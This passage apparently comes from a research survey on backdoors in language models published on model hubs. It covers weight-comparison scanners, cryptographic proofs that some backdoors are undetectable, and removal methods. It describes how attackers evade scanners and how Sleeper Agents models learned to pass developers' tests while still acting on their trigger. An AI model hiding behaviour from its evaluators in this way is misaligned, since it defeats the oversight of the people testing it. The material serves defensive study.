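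*LoRAScan* (2026) takes this approach with fine-tuning adapters. It checks the adapter's calculations for sudden spikes and rejects the prompt if it finds one. In a test with 12,475 triggered prompts and the same number of clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and 3.4% of the clean ones. At that rate, someone who sent 100 ordinary messages a day would have about three blocked, and many users would be annoyed enough to turn the protection off.

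*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker who knows which probe a defender uses could also train the backdoor to evade it. The AUROC above 99% was measured on models whose makers weren't trying to evade the probe.

### Comparing a model with its declared base

If a publisher says that a model is a fine-tuned version of a known original, a hub can study just the difference between them:

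ΔW = W(new model) − W(base)

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested this on the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3. The planted backdoor made the model write code that contacted a web address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". Without running any text through the models, a script worked out which words the weight change ΔW affected most and listed them on one page. A language model then read the page and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change, and decided whether the new model did anything else that could affect security.

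It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%), and it described the altered address correctly in all 40. It flagged only one of the 47 when the statement said the change of address was intentional. This is an important advantage over scanners that flag any unusual behaviour, because a company might have a good reason to move its software to a new address.

However, the method missed all 48 backdoored adapters and all 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the address. A smaller language model that read the same pages flagged none of the 47. Bulut also had to train up to 30 clean versions of the base to learn what ordinary fine-tuning looks like. A hub could perhaps reuse such a set for every model derived from the same base. But Bulut's clean versions used the same kind of tasks and training settings as the models under review, and a hub's uploads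 would vary much more.

A comparison that took less computation did better. Bulut ran the base and the new model on six ordinary tasks, 12 short runs in total, and listed the words that the new model had become more likely to use. From this list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks did not contain the trigger, so the backdoor must have slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even when it was inactive. It is uncertain whether larger models show the same effect. In a small trial on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the weights method flagged all nine backdoored models and none of 27 clean ones, but that is still a tiny model by current standards.

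Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models with clean examples for comparison, but became much weaker on large, complex ones. Reconstructing triggers was slower but arguably more successful. They call language models an unsolved problem because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

Some recent methods don't need a clean base model. Zeng and colleagues let language models inspect and run one complete set of weights, and these auditors could identify models in which a few neurons had been rewritten. According to Bulut, one auditor flagged two of 103 unedited public models, while the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102. A scanner can avoid false alarms by giving no verdict, as ModelScan's results on malicious files also show.

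*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when an attacker knows the defence. Khilar's method recovers part of the trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights. But an attacker can plant the backdoor outside the layers that the method examines and disguise the untouched layers with harmless changes. Against this attack, the method succeeded on none of 16 models. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. High detection rates against unsuspecting attackers may therefore not last long once a hub announces which scanner it uses.

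### The cryptographic limit

Attackers and defenders could go on improving their methods indefinitely, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that in some cases the attacker is certain to win. Let h be a model from an honest developer, h̃ a backdoored one, and D any efficient test that returns 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

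|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

A test that flagged 85% of the backdoored models would then also flag about 85% of the clean ones, so the hub could not use it to tell the two apart.

The first of two main results applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature. An applicant who knows the secret signing key can change a few unimportant digits in a loan request so that they form a valid signature, and the classifier then approves the loan. A tester who can only submit requests would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. But a hub has the model's files and may be able to spot the added check, so this result matters more for models available only through an online service.

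The second result holds even if the tester can read the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training method and tampers only with its random starting numbers. Finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. The proof covers two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of a standard type. It doesn't cover language models, which have dozens of layers and a different structure.

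Two studies from 2026 extend the white-box result, which covers testers who can read the weights, to larger networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including some transformers. On one standard image dataset, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time. The attack hides the backdoor under random noise in the weights, and the proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from the same model with only noise added. Someone who had the original model could still see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

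*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further by showing that, for a class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester find the backdoor. These networks need a fixed random first layer and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical, which is a narrower ability than making an agent run a command.

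The closest result for language models is *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). It assumes that honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which is far too slow for practical use. Other researchers have built transformer backdoors whose triggers no efficient method can find, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that an inspector might still detect that such a model has been altered. So it is unproven whether a backdoor in an ordinary language model can evade every test, and a hub that finds nothing has not shown that the model is clean.

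*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers some reassurance about backdoors that come only from poisoned training examples. If a model learned to recognise the trigger from m labelled examples, a defender with m similar examples can repeat the training to get another model that recognises it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

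Kaneko's result depends on examples of trigger prompts, and a hub has none that it knows of until someone notices an attack. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggers and want to block variations. It also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

### Can a defender remove a backdoor without finding it?

People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for a way to neutralise backdoors that nobody can detect. Their simplest example is a program P that should add two numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and asks for three other sums:

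x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The first two questions give the values in brackets, and the third adds them. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u and takes the most common result, that result will be wrong about 1% of the time. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum.

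The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers roughly follow certain kinds of formula, such as linear or polynomial ones. Nobody knows how to split a request like "write a login page" into random questions whose answers combine into the right answer, so for language models the idea is promising but not yet a defence.

Practical removal methods usually retrain the model or disable parts of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved removal when the trigger was unknown. This method trains a model to behave well while its internal activations are pushed towards bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Turning off some internal features suppressed the language change, but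 the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

### Do backdoors survive training, merging and quantization?

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived reinforcement learning, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it. They were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

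Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, it weakened backdoors in some image classifiers, but not consistently enough to count as a defence. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors from poisoned web text also survived when they trained the models on clean data to act as agents. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few thousand company documents therefore cannot rely on this to remove a backdoor.

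*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activated a backdoor, so the published model could pass tests that models fine-tuned from it would fail.

Merging has no single effect. Suppose an attacker has added a correction uvᵀ to one of a model's weight matrices, as in PoisonGPT, and somebody averages the model with an unaltered copy of the original:

½(W + uvᵀ) + ½W = W + ½uvᵀ

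The merged model keeps half of the correction. That may be too weak to change the reply, or the attacker may have made the correction strong enough that half still works. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors that attackers design to depend on merging.

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, so in most cases it will probably preserve a backdoor too. Heavier compression causes larger rounding errors, which might destroy a fragile backdoor. Quantization can also activate a backdoor, as in the attacks described earlier that become active only after quantization.

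A hub therefore can't assume a derived model is clean because its base model passed a scan, and would have to scan each one separately. Scanning is much easier once somebody knows the trigger, because the hub can put it in a few prompts, run them on every derived model it can identify and see which ones react.

### Why one discovery doesn't expose every copy

When analysts find a malicious package, they can use its hash to find exact copies. If the attacker alters the file, analysts can often still find it by searching for distinctive lines of code. Hashes work for exact copies of a poisoned model too, but there is no good equivalent of the code search for altered versions. An attacker can fine-tune the same base model ten times on the same poisoned examples, in a different random order each time. All ten models may respond to the trigger, but nearly every weight will differ slightly between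 them, and the ten may not share any group of weights that analysts could search for.

A known trigger can partly replace the missing fingerprint. A hub could try it on every language model it stores, and because backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their trigger, this might also expose some with similar triggers. But the attacker can choose a new trigger for the next upload with almost no extra work. A scanner can also look for signs of the tool used to insert the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five weight patterns that their own neuron-editing method creates. It could work whatever the trigger is, but it would probably miss backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't rewrite neurons in the same way.

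Defenders' biggest advantage is a trustworthy original to compare against. If someone uploads what they describe as an unmodified copy of a popular model, the hub can check in seconds by comparing hashes. If an attacker has rewritten seven neurons, comparing the weights with the original will show which ones, and the hub can ask why they changed. Fine-tuning makes this comparison harder because it legitimately changes nearly every weight. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.
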